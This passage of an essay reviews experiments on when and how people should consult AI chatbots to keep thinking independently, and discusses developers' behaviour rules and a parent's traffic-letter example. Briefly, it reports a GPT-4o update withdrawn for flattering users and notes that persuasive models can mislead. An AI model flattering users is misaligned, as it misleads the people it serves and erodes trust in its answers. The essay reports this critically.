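In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested a simpler version of late access on 130 people in Britain. They used two multiple-choice puzzles, the bat and ball and the Monty Hall problem (a game-show puzzle in which switching doors doubles the chance of winning). People working alone got 33% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT straight away got 49%, and those who saw each puzzle once without ChatGPT and then again with it got 67%.

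People who answered before they could use ChatGPT went on to send it an average of 1.33 of the ready-made prompts, compared with 0.63 for people who had it from the start. Their first answers were right only 38% of the time, while ChatGPT's replies were always right. The experiment therefore shows that people consulted a reliable source more after trying the problem, not that they thought harder. If the source had been unreliable, consulting it more could have lowered their scores. Seeing a puzzle for a second time may also have made them suspect that their first answer was wrong.

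Zhi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that favour attempting a task before getting AI help. In one, a model's explanations helped people learn mathematics most when they had tried the problem first. In the other, writers who had a model from the start produced less original ideas than writers who got it halfway through.

Teachers can plan lessons so that students reason on their own before consulting AI. Students in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) did this, consulting AI at two set points. The paper recommends comparing more schedules, since the best one may depend on the task and the student.

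Answering first is only partial protection against a persuasive model, as the study of causal-inference experts found.

### A tutor, two fallible classmates, or both

Most people talk to one assistant designed to give correct answers, but a model can also play a classmate who makes mistakes. The mathematics experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* used three characters, all running on GPT-5.2, a 2025 model. Bob was a tutor who gave hints and asked follow-up questions. Alice understood the concepts but made arithmetic mistakes, while Charlie calculated correctly but sometimes applied the wrong concept. The researchers told participants about these habits in advance.

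Each person answered two questions at the level of an American college entrance exam, on topics such as average speed, and discussed each question for five minutes with the characters in their group. After a minute of Tetris, they answered two similar questions alone. People who had met none of the characters got about 42% right, compared with 48% for those who had worked with Alice and Charlie, 59% for those with Bob, and 65% for those with all three.

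The researchers wanted about 600 usable participants but kept only 315 of the 614 they recruited. The rest failed checks for attention and authenticity, and many of them were probably bots. Bob's 17-point advantage over no help is fairly secure. Alice and Charlie added about six points whether or not Bob was there, but either gain could be due to chance. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's two answers as independent, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

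People who met no characters went straight to the next question without finding out whether their answer was right. The experiment therefore shows only that ten minutes with an AI tutor is better than no teaching, not that Bob is better than a page of worked solutions.

Participants rated Alice more harshly than Charlie on nearly every quality, although Charlie's use of the wrong concept is arguably a worse mistake than Alice's slips in addition. Perhaps Alice's mistakes were easier to see. The parent could make the same misjudgement. She would stop trusting a model that added up her cars wrongly, but might trust one that added them correctly and didn't account for through-drivers and school families behaving differently.

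The same paper tested AI roles in a writing task. People spent about five minutes on each of two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some wrote alone, some got feedback from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, and others got feedback from both models at once, each with a different role. On the argumentative essay, for example, one model raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence.

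Writing with one AI assistant raised essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and writing with two raised it by 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance. But essays written with one assistant had more similar ideas (average similarity 0.748) than essays written alone (0.735), while essays written with two were about as varied as those written alone (0.737).

These differences are small, and the gap between one assistant and two narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This study, too, excluded many people, leaving 247 of 419. The pair also differed from the single assistant in several ways at once, with two voices, two companies' models and two assigned roles. If the roles produced the benefit, a writer could get the same benefit by asking one model for two separate kinds of feedback.

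### Hints, questions and full answers

Unlike a full answer, a hint or a question leaves part of the task to the user. In the Turkish schools described earlier, ordinary GPT-4 lowered students' exam scores, while a version that gave hints avoided nearly all of that harm. But those students couldn't choose the kind of help they got, and most people use a chatbot that will give them a full answer if they ask for one.

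*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested teaching students to ask a chatbot for better help. In a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran, one group practised without a chatbot. A second could use GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, however they liked. A third used the same chatbot but was trained, and reminded each week, to ask for reasoning before answers, take one step at a time, test themselves and check what it told them. Everyone took the quizzes and the final exam without help.

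| Average score out of 100 | No chatbot | Free use | Guided use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth practice set | 51.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Fourth quiz, no help | 50.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| Final exam, no help | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |

On the last practice set, students who used the chatbot freely did best, and guided students did no better than those without one. But on the quiz about the same topic, the guided students scored much higher than the others.

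This is a promising result from a weak study. Of 57 students, 37 remained in the final analysis, about a dozen in each group. The researchers balanced the groups by early scores but didn't assign students at random. Before looking at the outcomes, they also regrouped four students according to how they had used the chatbot. Two free-use students had used it the way guided students were meant to, and two guided students hadn't. A student who asks careful questions without being told to is probably a good student already, so regrouping may have made guided use look more effective than it was. Even with the regrouping, only the quiz gap between guided students and those without a chatbot is reasonably clear. The guided group's leads over the free-use group, and both of its leads on the final exam, could be due to chance.

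The chat records show more clearly what training can change. After the regrouping, every record from the guided group showed a student asking for reasoning and not just answers, compared with 22% of records from the free-use group. Students asked for step-by-step hints in 41% of the guided records and 7% of the free-use records. Checking the chatbot's claims (41% against 30%) and self-testing (26% against 11%) were only slightly more common with guidance, and chance could explain both differences. People seem to adopt a habit more readily when it only changes what they type than when it requires extra work.

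Asking a learner questions can work much like giving hints, and the explain-back chatbot tested by Eleftheriou and colleagues may have worked this way. Neither method suits every request. The parent gains nothing from hints about which official can close a street, because she needs the fact and couldn't have worked it out. Hints make sense for a step she will have to do again or defend, such as predicting where the cars will go.

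### What developers tell their models to do

Users would need less training if models encouraged independent thinking by default. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it to train the model. Claude is meant to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and favour "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". One reason is that a model that nudges millions of people towards its opinions could make a whole society's views more alike.

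Askell and colleagues compare healthy reliance on AI to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia, and want people's trust to depend on how reliable the source is. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get different help.

It is hard to say whether a model that followed these rules would have kept "traffic evaporation" out of the parent's letter. She asked for a more persuasive draft and got one. On reflection, she would hardly have wanted a phrase she couldn't explain to a councillor, but she never mentioned that anyone might question her. A sensible model might have added a line explaining the phrase, and would have been much more likely to do so if she had said she would have to defend the letter in person.

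Under the constitution, Claude should engage critically with speculative ideas and avoid "empty validation". The constitution also distinguishes Claude's sincere assessments from text it writes on request, such as a list of counterarguments, which need not reflect its own view. A user who wants Claude's honest opinion can therefore ask what it thinks is wrong with a plan, since asking for "the case against my plan" invites it to play devil's advocate. Users can also ask for blunt feedback.

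OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". Under the February 2025 version, as quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), the assistant should not "just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests. That version also has a section called "Seek the truth together".

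These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, and both companies recognise that their models may not comply. Anthropic promises to use its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, to report where Claude falls short of the constitution. OpenAI has begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle.

The best-known failure came a couple of months after OpenAI wrote its rule in the February version of the Model Spec, when the company released a GPT-4o update that it then withdrew for flattering users. OpenAI, which trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Developers can get models to follow some rules reliably. For example, GPT-5.2 almost always refused when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. Researchers can check for a refusal by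 reading the reply, but to find out whether a model encourages independent thinking, they would have to give people versions trained with and without that aim, then test how well those people reason alone.

### Whether people will accept the extra effort

People may avoid help that makes them work. Writers with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused than writers with one, and found the support less helpful. One writer complained that ChatGPT "just kept suggesting counterarguments", which the researchers had set it up to do. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly than critical ones. ChatGPT has a study mode that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, but users have to turn it on.

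I

think this objection is strong against any plan that relies on people choosing the harder option every time.

This objection is weaker against designs that ask little of people. In *Thinking Twice*, people could skip giving an unaided answer first, and offering that step was still associated with higher scores. A person can also make the choice in advance, for example by saving an instruction for the AI to give hints first, or by drafting on paper before opening the laptop.

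A study mode that users have to turn on will mostly help people who already want to think for themselves. The Chinese pupils who rushed through their homework with AI probably wouldn't have turned one on. For such users, Zhi and colleagues suggest software that asks how much time they have, or that detects tasks needing critical thought and encourages users to try them before getting help. They recognise that these prompts would annoy people who want quick help with something routine.

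Experts complain instead that they already know how to do the work. A traffic engineer who answers thirty letters a month about school streets gains little from drafting each one unaided, and a tutor's questions would waste her time. The experiments on timing tested people on unfamiliar problems, so they don't show how much she would lose by asking the model first. Zhi and colleagues expect some experts to delay using AI without being told to.

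For routine letters, the engineer is right. When a case is unusual, her expertise makes a first attempt quicker and more useful. She can write down a forecast in two minutes, and it may draw on something the model has no information about, such as a bridge repair due in the spring. She might also do an occasional routine case alone to keep in practice, though evidence that experts lose skills by using AI is still limited.

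### The letter, step by step

Suppose the parent has a free evening and starts her letter again. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, and some of its steps have more support than others.

1. She drafts for half an hour before opening a chat. She proposes closing the street at drop-off time and predicts that the 50 through-drivers will move to the next road and that 30 of the 90 school families will walk. She also lists every other remedy she can think of, including cutting back the hedge. Experiments support this step. People with thirty minutes remembered more when they worked without a chatbot, and the writers in Dong and Yakura's study kept their metaphors varied when they chose one before seeing the AI's suggestions.

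2. She looks up who has the power to close a street, asks for a full answer with links, and opens the council's own page. The Middlebury experiment gives some support for using a model to learn facts. Only argument supports asking for a full answer here instead of hints.

3. She opens two fresh chats. In one, she asks what the model honestly thinks is the biggest weakness in her plan, and in the other, she asks it to check her figures and assumptions. She tells both not to write any replies for her. The experiment with paired assistants gives weak support for splitting the roles. Asking for an honest opinion and forbidding replies rest on argument.

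4. One model objects that her forecast is incomplete. She asks for a hint, and it asks what the other school families will do. She realises that 60 of them will still drive, so the next road could get 110 extra cars and not 50. Experiments in mathematics, and more tentatively in statistics, support asking for hints. Applying that to a letter is an extrapolation.

5. She changes her request to a two-week trial with traffic counts on both roads, plus a walking bus, and writes down what result would make her drop the closure. The Bocconi students trained in causal reasoning stated such conditions more often, but the idea that doing so will improve her plan rests on argument.

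6. She lets a model tidy the wording, and it offers "traffic evaporation". She can now restate the idea and test it against her own count, so she writes that about 30 of the 140 cars might disappear. Checking each new phrase in this way rests on argument.

7. The next day, with the chat closed, she explains the plan to a neighbour who thinks it is a mistake. The experiments on explaining a mechanism and on authentic dissent, neither of which involved a chatbot, support this step.

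If she had only ten minutes before the council's deadline, she should open the chat first. When time was short, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it near the end. She wouldn't have time for most of the other steps, but she could still leave out any sentence she couldn't explain.
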